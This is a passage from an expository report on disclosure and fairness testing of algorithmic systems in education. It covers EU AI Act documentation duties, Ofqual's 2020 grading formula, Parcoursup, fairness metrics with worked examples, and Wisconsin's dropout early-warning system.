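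If a larger sample confirmed the gain, the opaque model would find about 40 more strong applicants among the 5,000. It would still fail the procedure if its explanations were unreliable, and those 40 applicants may find that too strict. The university could instead keep the interpretable shortlist and have staff read some extra applications that only the opaque model ranks highly. That would capture part of the gain without rejecting anyone because of a model nobody can follow. The university should check whether lengthening the interpretable shortlist by the same number would do as well.

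The recommender needs different evidence. A school system could randomly assign 20 classes to the opaque version and 20 to an interpretable one, and give them all the same test. Suppose the opaque version's classes average 1.5 points more out of 100, and class averages have a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 1.5 ± 1.96 × 5 × √(2/20), or about 1.6 points worse to 4.6 points better. Serious harm is therefore unlikely, which is enough when a student can skip a bad question, though the trial does not establish a gain. The school system could reasonably choose either version, and might prefer the interpretable one because teachers can check it.

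This answer holds only while students can skip questions and teachers can override the recommender. If the school makes it compulsory and lets it control who moves on to new topics, small errors can add up over a year. The stakes would then be high and the harm hard to undo, so the opaque version would have to pass the same tests as the admissions ranker.

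## Choosing what must be disclosed, and to whom

A school that has chosen a model still has to decide how much to tell people about it. A regulator investigating a complaint may need the test logs, which would be useless to a parent who wants a page in plain language. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires four documents, each for a different kind of reader.

| Reader | Document | Writer | Legal basis |
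|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Technical file | Developer | Article 11, Annex IV |
| School | Instructions for use | Developer | Article 13(3) |
| Public | Register entry | Developer, plus the school if it is a public authority | Article 49, Annex VIII |
| Students and parents | Notice | School | Article 26(11) |

The July 2026 law that postponed the high-risk rules also changed some of their content. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes.

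### The technical file

Annex IV requires the developer to keep a file describing how it built the system, whether it started from another company's model, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, and how it was labelled. The file must also include dated and signed test reports, the system's accuracy for particular groups, and the harms the developer can foresee. The developer must finish the file before the product goes on sale and keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies may use a shorter form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger ones.

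If a product runs on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information the model's developer will provide. This should make it harder for the product's supplier to tell a regulator that it knows nothing about the training data.

The file may have no readers outside the company, because developers of educational systems normally check their own compliance and no outside body has to read it before the product goes on sale. An authority can demand it later. A body that enforces equality law can also obtain it through that authority, and could therefore see error rates that the school using the product has never seen. The European Union's amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote the power to obtain the file this way.

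### The instructions a school receives

Under Article 13(3), the instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or cause harm. They must also explain how staff should oversee the system, what maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to read its logs.

The wording is weaker on fairness. The developer must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so it could give the school one overall figure and leave the group figures in the technical file. A school should ask for them before it buys.

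It should also ask for recall and the false-positive rate, because it can use them to estimate precision for its own students. If *b* is the share of its students who will not graduate on time, then

precision = (recall × *b*) / [recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*)]

The graduation scorecard has a recall of 45% and a false-positive rate of 6.1%. In a district where 20% of students will not graduate on time, its precision would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.049), or about 65%, compared with 45% in the district that tested it. This estimate assumes that both rates carry over to the new district, which the school should check against its own past records.

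### The public register

The developer of a high-risk system must enter the system's name, purpose, inputs and basic operating logic in an EU database. It must also upload the instructions for use, so anyone will be able to read the accuracy figures the developer gives to schools.

A public authority that uses a high-risk system must also register that use and include summaries of its impact assessment and any data-protection assessment. If the developer has not registered the system, the authority must not use it. Private universities do not have to register their use, so an applicant could look up an admissions product but not find out which private universities use it.

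The 2026 amendments shortened the entry for a listed system whose developer claims an exemption. The developer still names the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where it sells the product. If a company claims that its cheating detector merely improves a completed human activity, a students' union will see the claim but not the argument for it. The European Union says the change reduces costs and notes that authorities can still request the full assessment. The saving seems small, since the developer has to write that assessment anyway, and the change removes the part of the entry that outsiders could most easily have challenged.

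The start date of the duty to register is also unclear. The postponement to December 2027 covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in a later section. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* relays a report that registration appears to have been delayed until the second half of 2027, although the wording could imply a deadline of 2 August 2026. The later date is probably right, because the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The European Commission's website for the database, *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, is labelled "POC", presumably short for "proof of concept".

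The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies, is organised around the decision a tool informs rather than the product itself. The body using the tool writes a short summary for the public and then a longer record. The record covers who is responsible, what process the tool replaced, which alternatives staff considered, how they use the output, and how people can appeal. A parent would learn more about what happens after the tool raises a flag from this record than from an EU entry. However, the template does not require error rates by group.

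The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. It is optional for schools and universities. By late November the register held only nine records, and the press reported that no department had added one since the announcement. A larger batch appeared within weeks. The government may have already planned to publish it, but the episode suggests that someone needs to check for missing entries even when publication is compulsory.

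### A notice for students and parents

Article 26(11) requires a school to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A notice such as "We use an AI system in grading" would arguably be enough. Under the Act's preamble, the notice should also cover the system's purpose and the type of decision, but a preamble does not create duties by itself. An early-warning system may not be on the high-risk list, in which case Article 26(11) would not require a notice.

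A district can send a better notice without waiting for the law. This one-page example is for the graduation scorecard.

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We use a scorecard to find students who may not graduate on time, so that we can offer help early. |
| Information used | Attendance, course results and suspensions from the past year. We do not score students on race, family income, disability or home language. |
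| How it works | A student gets 2 points for missing more than 10% of school days, 2 for failing a core course and 1 for a suspension. We flag students with 3 points or more. |
| How often it is wrong | We tested it on 10,000 past students. It flagged 1,000, and 550 of them graduated on time. It missed 550 of the 1,000 who did not. |
| Errors by home language | Of every 100 students who graduated on time, it wrongly flagged about 5 who speak English at home and 10 who speak another language. Of every 100 who did not, it missed about 53 and 60. |
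| Who decides | A counsellor reads the student's record, talks to the student and decides whether to offer help. You may decline. We do not use flags for grades, discipline or course placement. |
| Mistakes | You may ask for your child's points and the records behind them. We will answer within 10 school days. |
| Contact | [Name, job title, telephone, email, and languages spoken] |

The row on home language splits the district's results by whether students speak English at home. Among those who do, the scorecard wrongly flagged 380 of the 7,300 who graduated on time and missed 370 of the 700 who did not. Among those who speak another language at home, it wrongly flagged 170 of 1,700 and missed 180 of 300. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 89% would have hidden this difference. A district reluctant to print this row should reduce the difference, or be ready to justify it, before using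 the scorecard.

For an opaque model, the third row would have to list the main inputs and include a statement that staff cannot trace how the model combines them. A flagged student also needs individual reasons, which a general notice cannot give.

### England in 2020: a simple formula published too late

A simple, public formula can still fail. After the British government cancelled the summer exams in March 2020, students in England were to receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the exam regulator's own account. By 12 June, teachers had submitted an estimated grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students within their school.

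The estimates were more generous than past results, so Ofqual used a formula to bring them into line. People chose the method by hand, so it might not count as AI under the EU's definition, but a trained model would raise the same questions about disclosure. For a large class, the share of students receiving a given grade was

share = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the previous three years. *q* is the share predicted for this year's students from their earlier exam results, *p* is the share the same method would have predicted for the students in those three years, and *r* is the share of this year's students whose earlier results were on record.

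A hypothetical school has 20 students in A-level mathematics. In past years, 20% got an A or better. Earlier exam results predict 30% for this year's class and 24% for previous classes, and 80% of this year's class have those results on record. The formula gives 20 + 0.8 × (30 − 24), or about 25%, which is five students. If the teacher had estimated that eight students would get an A or better, those ranked sixth to eighth would drop to a B. The process used the teacher's ranking of students but not the estimated grades, and a final step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally.

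Small classes had different rules because they had too few past results to be reliable. In classes of about five students or fewer, counting current and past entries, students received their teachers' estimated grades. For classes of about 5 to 15, the model combined the estimates with the formula's results. Since the estimates were generous, students in small classes did better, and private schools tend to have small classes. The share of A grades or better rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

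About 39% of the A-level grades that students in England received on 13 August 2020 were lower than their teachers' estimates. The government abandoned the results four days later, after protests. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students eventually kept the higher of the teacher's estimate and the calculated grade.

Ofqual said in the spring that it would use schools' past results, but the details came out slowly. Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) appeared on 7 July without a description of the standardisation process, which Ofqual added later. A parliamentary committee asked for immediate publication that month. The full account came out on results day and ran to 319 pages, with a five-page summary, according to FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020*. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts,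 but they did not take part because Ofqual's confidentiality agreement would have restricted what they could say about the model afterwards.

Ofqual could have published the formula at any time in the nine weeks after teachers submitted their rankings. By then, schools could no longer adjust the rankings to exploit it. Anyone who knew that private schools have smaller classes could then have predicted who would gain from the class-size rule. A drawback of early publication is that some schools could have worked out their students' grades before results day. The public might have rejected the formula just as firmly in July, but universities would not yet have confirmed or refused places based on grades that the government was about to withdraw.

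### Parcoursup: open matching, closed rankings

France has published the code for the central part of its admissions platform, Parcoursup, since 2018. Each degree programme ranks its applicants, and the central software then sends offers in that order, adjusted for quotas such as places for students on grants. Many programmes first rank applicants by a weighted average of their marks, and a committee of teachers then reviews the ranking. The 2018 law that created the system let programmes keep these calculations secret to protect the committees' deliberations. An outsider could therefore verify that the software had followed the rankings, but could not find out why an applicant was ranked 900th.

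UNEF, a students' union, challenged the secrecy in court. Its lawyer, Paul Mathonnet, argued that defining a calculation is not part of deliberating, so disclosing it reveals nothing about the deliberations (AEF info, *QPC Parcoursup*, 2020). This is persuasive for weights that a committee fixes in advance and applies to everyone, but less so for changes it makes while discussing individual applicants.

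France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, ruled on the case in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020). It recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents but let the law stand on one condition. Each institution must give an account of the criteria it used and state whether it used algorithms, as AFP's *Parcoursup* (2020) reported, but it may wait until the admissions round has ended.

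UNEF's *Parcoursup* (2020) announced that institutions would have to publish the algorithms themselves, but the court's condition did not go that far. In a later answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government maintained that committees may still withhold their algorithms, and said that programmes publish more than 11,000 reports a year on their criteria. The government also argues that teachers, not an algorithm, decide on each application. The law still appears to let committees withhold their algorithms, although programmes' pages on the platform have also shown the approximate weight of each broad criterion since 2023.

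Opinions differ on whether this is enough. A parliamentary evaluation in July 2020 found that the reports and a 2019 decree on general criteria together struck a balance. A member of parliament later cited the national audit office's criticism of the platform's transparency and complained that applicants could not assess their chances.

A list of criteria without exact weights does not determine how applicants rank. Suppose one applicant has 16 out of 20 in mathematics and 10 in French, and another has 11 and 16. The first leads by 14.2 to 12.5 if mathematics counts for 70% and French for 30%, but trails by 11.8 to 14.5 if those weights are reversed. A report stating that the programme "considered marks in mathematics and French" would be accurate in both cases. A report published after the admissions round also comes too late for that year's applicants, though it can help the next year's.

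The AI Act may do little to change this. If teachers choose the weights by hand, the calculation probably isn't an AI system, and none of the four documents is compulsory. A ministry that wants to know how universities rank applicants should write a rule covering any formula that affects admission, however simple.

### Trade secrets

Developers object that disclosure would help competitors copy their products, a concern that is partly justified for source code and training methods but not for the information students need most. A competitor could not rebuild a model from knowing, for example, that it wrongly flags 10% of one group. The list of inputs is hardly secret either, since the school has to supply them. If a regulator needs confidential details, it can read the technical file without making it public.

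The Act also gives developers limited grounds for secrecy. Its trade-secret clause in Article 25 mainly protects information that an original developer hands over when another company or a school takes on the developer's legal duties. Article 13 has no such exception, so a supplier should not be able to cite trade secrecy to withhold its accuracy figures from a school.

Disclosure is harder to settle when people cannot check a decision without seeing the secret itself. The school district in Houston, Texas, scored teachers with a private company's undisclosed formula and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to proceed because they had no way to verify their scores. The judge did not order the company to reveal the formula, but reasoned that the district would have to give up the policy if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible.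 The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. By the same reasoning, a developer can keep its admissions model secret, but a university should then use something else to reject applicants.

### Gaming

People who know the criteria may try to meet them without improving at what the criteria are supposed to measure. How much this matters depends on what meeting the criteria involves. If a programme reveals that mathematics counts for 70%, most applicants can respond only by getting better at mathematics or applying elsewhere, and both responses are useful. Students learn nothing by padding an essay for a scorer that rewards length, but that is a fault in the criterion. Keeping it secret mainly benefits families who can pay an adviser to work it out.

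Under a fully public rule in Texas, state universities automatically admitted students from the top tenth of each high school class. *Jockeying for Position* (Cullen, Long and Reback, 2013) found that some students who stood to gain chose a less competitive high school to improve their rank. The effect on who qualified was slight, so this gaming did not make the rule unworkable.

Cheating detection is different because full disclosure would help students evade it. A student who knows that the software flags anyone who looks away for 12 seconds can look away for 11. The exam body should publish the kinds of behaviour the software records and how often it wrongly flags students, but give the exact thresholds only to the regulator.

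The risk with the graduation scorecard comes from staff. A student gains little by avoiding a flag that brings an offer of tutoring, but a school under pressure to flag fewer students could record absences as something else. Keeping the points secret from families would not prevent this, because the staff who enter the data are likely to know the points anyway.

### Notices nobody reads

The objection that people ignore notices is largely true. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms requiring their first-born child as payment.

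Even if few families read a general notice, it can help a district find errors that affect many students. Suppose a faulty attendance code adds two points to the scores of 400 students, 3% of families read the notice and ask for the points, and half of those recognise the mistake. Each affected family then has a 1.5% chance of reporting it. If families act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.985⁴⁰⁰, or 99.8%. For a mistake in a single student's record, the chance is only 1.5%. A general notice therefore does little for a student with an isolated error, who needs a message when the flag appears.

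Longer notices are not necessarily better. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, gave 103 students in an online course different amounts of information about how the course had adjusted their peer-assessed grades. Among students whose grade was lower than they had expected, a short explanation of the procedure restored trust, but adding the underlying marks and calculations removed that benefit. Trust is a poor measure of whether a notice works, because a good notice should lower trust in a faulty system. Still, the result is a good reason to put the detail behind a link.

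Some readers can also use the information better than others. Hurwitz and Smith (2018) studied the US government's College Scorecard, a website that began publishing graduates' earnings in 2015. Each 10% increase in a college's reported earnings led to about 2.4% more students sending it their test scores. Nearly all of this increase came from students at well-resourced schools. Publishing an admissions model's criteria could likewise help advantaged applicants most, unless schools explain the criteria to everyone else.

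### When disclosure changes what institutions do

The clearest evidence that publishing error rates can improve a product comes from outside education. In 2018 researchers named three companies whose face-analysis software often misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the products about a year later in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Retest |
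|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |

Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% in the retest. The contrast suggests that the named companies responded to a published comparison with competitors, although this was not a controlled experiment and they might have improved anyway. Schools could produce similar comparisons if suppliers had to report error rates by group in a common format, which the AI Act does not prescribe.

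Duties that institutions can interpret for themselves have worked less well. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts no notice is breaking the law or is not covered by it.

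Article 26(11) avoids part of this problem because it also covers systems that assist a decision. But it still depends on the developer judging the system to be high-risk. A ministry could close that gap by requiring every school to publish a list of the systems that score, rank or flag its students, including those the school considers exempt.

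## Testing whether a system treats groups of students fairly

The graduation scorecard wrongly flags on-track students who speak a language other than English at home about twice as often as other on-track students. Whether this is unfair depends partly on what happens to flagged students, and the gap can look larger or smaller depending on how errors are counted. A district should therefore choose its method before it sees the results. It has to decide which groups to compare, which harm matters most, how to measure that harm, how much data it needs, how large a gap it will accept, and what it will do if the system fails the test.

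### Choosing the groups and the harm

The first groups to compare are those defined by characteristics in discrimination law, such as ethnicity, sex and disability. Others depend on how the system works. For software that watches students through a webcam, they include students with darker skin, students who wear glasses, and students whose disability makes them look away from the screen. For an essay scorer or a detector of AI-written text, they include students writing in a second language.

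Broad categories can hide differences. A "non-White" group may combine Asian, Black and Native American students, whose results can differ more from one another than from those of White students. But testing every possible subgroup can turn up gaps that are due to chance. A district that makes 20 comparisons of a perfectly fair system at the usual 95% confidence level should expect to find about one. The district can choose a few main groups in advance and check whether any other gap it notices appears again among the next year's students.

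The harm from a wrong prediction depends on what staff do with it. The worst mistake is missing a student who needs help if a flag leads to an offer of tutoring, but accusing an honest student if it starts a misconduct case. Schools can use the same flag for both support and discipline. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* reports that middle schools in Racine once used the state's dropout predictions to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A test based only on the developer's stated purpose would have missed this disciplinary use.

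### Five measures of fairness

Most fairness measures take an ordinary error measure and require it to be equal across groups:

- Equal false-positive rates: among students who do not have the outcome, the system wrongly flags the same share of each group.
- Equal recall: among students who do have the outcome, it catches the same share of each group.
- Equal precision: a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the student belongs to.
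- Calibration by group: of students given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome in every group.
- ABROCA: the area between two groups' ROC curves, where a smaller area means more similar performance.

The first three are easy to calculate for the scorecard.

| | English at home | Another language at home |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Will not graduate on time | 700 | 300 |
| Flagged correctly | 330 | 120 |
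| Flagged wrongly | 380 | 170 |
| False-positive rate | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| Recall | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| Precision | 46.5% | 41.4% |

The scorecard does worse on all three measures for students who speak another language. It gives points instead of probabilities, but the district could run a check similar to calibration by comparing how often students with three points miss graduation in each group.

ABROCA needs more explanation. A ROC curve plots a model's recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUC. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) proposed the measure in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*. It is

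ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(*t*) − ROC₂(*t*)| d*t*

where ROC₁(*t*) and ROC₂(*t*) are the two groups' recall at a false-positive rate of *t*.

Suppose the first group's ROC curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.6) to (1, 1), and the second's from (0, 0) through (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 1). Both have an AUC of 0.70, so comparing AUCs shows no difference. But the curves cross, and the area between them is about 0.067. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the model identifies 60% of true cases in the first group and 40% in the second.

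ABROCA is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is a poor final test because it counts differences at thresholds the school will never use and does not show which group is worse off. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2025) found that chance alone can inflate ABROCA when samples are small or the outcome is rare.

A more serious weakness is that ABROCA compares curves that each depend only on how the model ranks students within one group. If a model understated the risk of every student in one group by ten percentage points, ABROCA would not change, but a counsellor working down a single list ranked by predicted risk would reach those students too late.

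### Why a system cannot satisfy every measure

Take two groups of 1,000 students each. In group A, 300 will not graduate on time, and in group B, 100 will not. A model has 60% precision and 60% recall in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will not graduate on time | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 180 | 60 |
| Flagged wrongly | 120 | 40 |
| Will graduate on time | 700 | 900 |
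| False-positive rate | 17.1% | 4.4% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model identifies the same share of students who need help in each. But an on-track student in group A is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the other group.

This follows from arithmetic. If *p* is the share of a group with the outcome, then for every student in the group the model makes *p* × recall correct flags. Dividing by precision gives the total number of flags, so the number of wrong ones is *p* × recall × (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing that by the share of students without the outcome, 1 − *p*, gives

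FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, used this identity in 2017 to analyse risk scores for criminal defendants. If *p* differs between two groups, precision, recall and the false-positive rate cannot all be equal, unless the model flags nobody wrongly or catches nobody.

The district could make the false-positive rates match, but with the current model this would worsen the results for one of the groups. Lowering group A's rate to 4.4% while keeping precision at 60% would reduce recall there to 15.6%, so the model would catch about 47 of the 300 students who need help instead of 180. Raising group B's rate to 17.1% would mean wrongly flagging 154 students instead of 40, without helping anyone in group A. To avoid both outcomes, the district would need a better model for group A, with a precision of about 85% at the same recall.

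A developer can therefore nearly always find a measure on which its product looks fair, and a critic can nearly always find one on which it looks unfair. The choice should depend on the harm:

| Use of the output | Main measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offering help | Recall | The harm falls on students the system misses |
| Accusing or punishing | False-positive rate | The harm falls on students who did nothing wrong |
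| Serving as evidence to a panel | Precision | The panel will give every flag the same weight |
| Telling staff a percentage, or ranking students | Calibration by group | The same number should mean the same risk |

If a system is used to punish students, a school should set a maximum false-positive rate for each group as well as checking that the rates are equal, because a system could have equal rates and still accuse many innocent students in every group. If a system is used to offer help but the label itself does harm, for example by lowering teachers' expectations, the school should limit false positives as well as checking recall. It may then have to tolerate some gap between groups on both measures.

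All of these measures rely on the recorded outcome being correct. That assumption is mostly reasonable for graduation but often not for cheating, because a university learns of cheating only among the students it investigates. If invigilators suspect one group more readily, the records will contain more proven cases from that group, and a model that reproduces this pattern can pass every test above.

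### How much data, and how large a gap

Recall is calculated only from the students who have the outcome, so a large group can still provide little evidence. In a group of 50 students where 5 will not graduate on time, misclassifying one of those 5 lowers recall by 20 percentage points.

For the scorecard, the gap in recall is 7.1 points. A rough 95% range is

7.1 ± 1.96 × √(47.1 × 52.9/700 + 40 × 60/300)

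or from 0.5 to 13.8 points. Suppose the district had decided beforehand that it would accept a gap of at most 10 points. Whether the scorecard passes then depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. If a system passes unless its gap is statistically significant, schools with little data will pass almost anything. A safer rule passes a system only if the whole range lies below the limit and fails it only if the whole range lies above. The scorecard does neither, so the district has not shown that it is fair enough.

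This rule also implies a minimum sample. With recall near 50%, the range extends 10 points either way when each group contains about 190 students with the outcome. With fewer, a system could not pass a 10-point limit even if its measured recall were identical in both groups. If one student in ten has the outcome, the smaller group needs about 1,900 students, more than most districts have in a single year. Districts can combine several years of data, test jointly with their neighbours, or require the developer to test across its clients. If the data are still insufficient, staff can read the records of every student the system missed. Leaving a small group out of the report would be the worst response, because nobody would then check whether the system treats that group unfairly.

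The limit is a policy choice, and common rules of thumb can mislead. US employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths" rule, under which a group's selection rate raises concern if it is below 80% of the highest group's. The scorecard clearly fails this test on false-positive rates (5.2% is 52% of 10.0%) but easily passes it on the share of on-track students correctly left alone (90.0% is 95% of 94.8%), even though both measures describe the same students and the same errors. A limit in percentage points avoids this ambiguity, but it can be too lenient when the harm is rare. If an exam monitor falsely accuses 0.2% of one group and 1% of another, the gap is less than a point, yet students in the second group face five times the risk. For serious accusations, a school should limit both the difference and the ratio of the error rates.

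### What happens when a system fails

Before the test, the district should write down what it will do if the system fails, because afterwards there will be pressure to explain the result away. If the system does fail, the district first needs to find the cause. For example, the scorecard may miss students who speak another language because many arrived recently and have no attendance record from their last school. Better records would then help more than a better model. A faulty outcome measure, an input that means different things in different groups, or a threshold set for the majority would each need a different remedy.

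Setting a lower threshold for one group can quickly close a gap in recall, but it treats students differently because of their group, which may be unlawful. Lowering the threshold for everyone is simpler and raises overall recall, but may not narrow the gap. The district must therefore test again, on students whose data it did not use to choose the fix.

Whether to switch the system off in the meantime depends on its use. If a school uses it to accuse students, the school should switch it off until it passes the test, and should reopen the cases it influenced. Switching off the scorecard would take help away from up to 450 students a year, so the district could keep it for a fixed period and ask teachers to nominate students it misses.

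### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin used a system of this kind for about a decade, and the system's two best-known evaluations seem to contradict each other. In 2011, according to The Markup, the state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. The governor instead cut nearly $800 million from state funding for public schools, including the grant money. DPI began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 as a cheaper way to reduce racial gaps in graduation rates.

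*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes how DEWS worked. The system combined methods such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees in an ensemble, and used more than 40 inputs, including race, sex, family income, test scores, school size and the share of the year group who were not White. Every year, DPI trained new models for each grade on the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. Those students had to finish high school first, so the 2020–21 model for eighth graders learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

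DEWS estimated each student's probability of graduating on time. It labelled a student high-risk if that probability, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%. It labelled about 11% of students high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. High-school counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which incoming students to look at first.

The predictions were far better than chance, with an AUC of 0.80 on roughly 215,000 eighth graders. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. Even so, most students labelled high-risk graduated on time, and The Markup puts the share of wrong high-risk predictions at nearly three-quarters.

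The argument over race began with a 2021 DPI analysis. In *False Alarm*, the main article of The Markup's investigation, Todd Feathers (2023) reported that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Feathers defined this rate as the share of students predicted not to graduate on time who graduated on time.

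That definition is hard to reconcile with the findings of Perdomo and colleagues. Non-White students were less likely to graduate than White students with the same score, so flags on non-White students should have been right more often. DPI most likely calculated false-positive rates, meaning the share of eventual graduates whom the system had flagged. These rates can differ widely between groups even when precision and recall are the same, as the identity above shows. In 2019–20, about 6% of White students and 25% of Black students did not graduate on time. If precision were 30% and recall 50% for both groups, the false-positive rates would be about 7% for White students and 39% for Black students.

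On this reading, much of the reported gap came from the difference in graduation rates. The harm to Black students who were going to graduate is the same either way, because far more of them were wrongly labelled. Students told The Markup that the labels were stigmatising and discouraging. A DPI spokesperson replied that the analysis was not racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". The identity partly supports this reply, but it does not justify using the label in ways that harm students who receive it by mistake.

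Perdomo and colleagues found a different kind of unfairness, in the order in which students would be helped. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had a DEWS score of around 35% and non-White students a score closer to 60%. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White students before equally at-risk non-White students. Students without disabilities and those from better-off families would likewise have been reached before equally at-risk peers. DEWS was more accurate about disadvantaged students' risk but still put them further down the list. It failed calibration by group, which is the right measure for a ranked list, and the researchers advised correcting this when training the model.

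### Did the labels help anyone?

To estimate the effect of the high-risk label, Perdomo and colleagues compared students who scored just above and just below the cut-off. These students are nearly alike apart from the label, so the label probably explains any jump in graduation rates at the cut-off. It raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% range from −2 to 12. Moving from low to moderate risk added about 2 points, with a range from −3 to 7.

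The study is less conclusive than The Markup's summary, which said DEWS "has had no effect" on students labelled high-risk. The data, from 1,888 students near the cut-off, could not distinguish an improvement of 5 points from none. An improvement of that size would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate also does not cover students far from the cut-off or districts that did not log in to see the scores.

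Poor support may have limited any benefit. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. The state's guide for schools did not mention that race, sex and eligibility for subsidised lunches were inputs.

The researchers then asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on every input and another using only facts about schools and districts, such as school size, spending per student and average test scores, and tested both on about 40,000 students. Of the 11% of students whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-based model. In a grade of about 65,000 students, each model's list would contain 7,150. If support adds 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone not already almost certain to graduate, either list would produce about 358 extra graduates.

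This equality assumes that support works equally well for everyone on either list. If support instead helped one in ten of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time, the full model's list would produce about 279 extra on-time graduates and the school-based list about 229. But Perdomo and colleagues point out that students on the school-based list had higher attendance and test scores and may be easier to help, which would favor that list. Nobody knows which is true, so the claim that school-level targeting works as well is plausible but unproven.

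School-level targeting has other advantages. It doesn't require a file on each child or label anyone, and it can fund things like smaller classes. Its main fault is overlooking struggling students in successful districts. It suits Wisconsin particularly well because the state's schools are so segregated that five of them account for a tenth of all students who leave without a diploma. The researchers caution against applying the result to places such as New York City.

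Wisconsin DPI told districts that it was pausing the system from 12 October 2023 to explore tools that better met their needs. In August 2026, its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* still described the future of the predictions as under evaluation.

### Whether race should be an input

The best argument for including race in a model is that the same record can mean different things for different students. If schools suspend Black students for behaviour that gets White students a warning, a suspension is weaker evidence that a Black student is at risk. A model can give that suspension less weight only if race is one of its inputs. Otherwise, it will overstate the Black student's risk.

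A model can still treat students differently by race when race is not an input, because income, postcode and the make-up of the school carry much of the same information. The Dutch agency that checked student grants for fraud singled out students with a migration background, although it did not use ethnicity as an input.

But students cannot change their race, and a teacher who sees a red label may expect less of a student without knowing that race contributed to the label. United States law also allows a public body to classify people by race only if this is "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropouts is such an interest, but García Mathewson explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that a system that may not prevent any dropouts is hard to defend on that ground. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told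 García Mathewson that stigma without a demonstrable benefit could amount to a civil-rights violation, and that schools should use aggregate data where it is good enough.

DEWS also shows that including race as an input does not ensure fair treatment, since the model still ranked equally at-risk non-White students too low. Within a given school environment, race and the other individual inputs were only weakly related to graduation. However, Perdomo and colleagues removed all the individual inputs at once, so their results do not show what race alone contributed. Their school-based model also still included the racial make-up of districts.

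On balance, a school should not use race to calculate the score, but should keep it in the data used for testing. A developer who wants to use race as an input should have to train the model with and without it, and show that including it improves recall for a disadvantaged group and that no other input would do the same.

### A complaint about exam monitoring in the Netherlands

Students rarely have the data to run any of these tests. Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, had to take exams at home during the pandemic under Proctorio, a monitoring program that checks whether a face is visible. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022), the software sometimes failed to find her face and ejected her from an exam with messages such as "room too dark". Pocornie, who is Black, suspected her skin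 colour was the reason. The university denied discrimination and blamed an unstable internet connection, and Proctorio said an external investigation had found nothing wrong.

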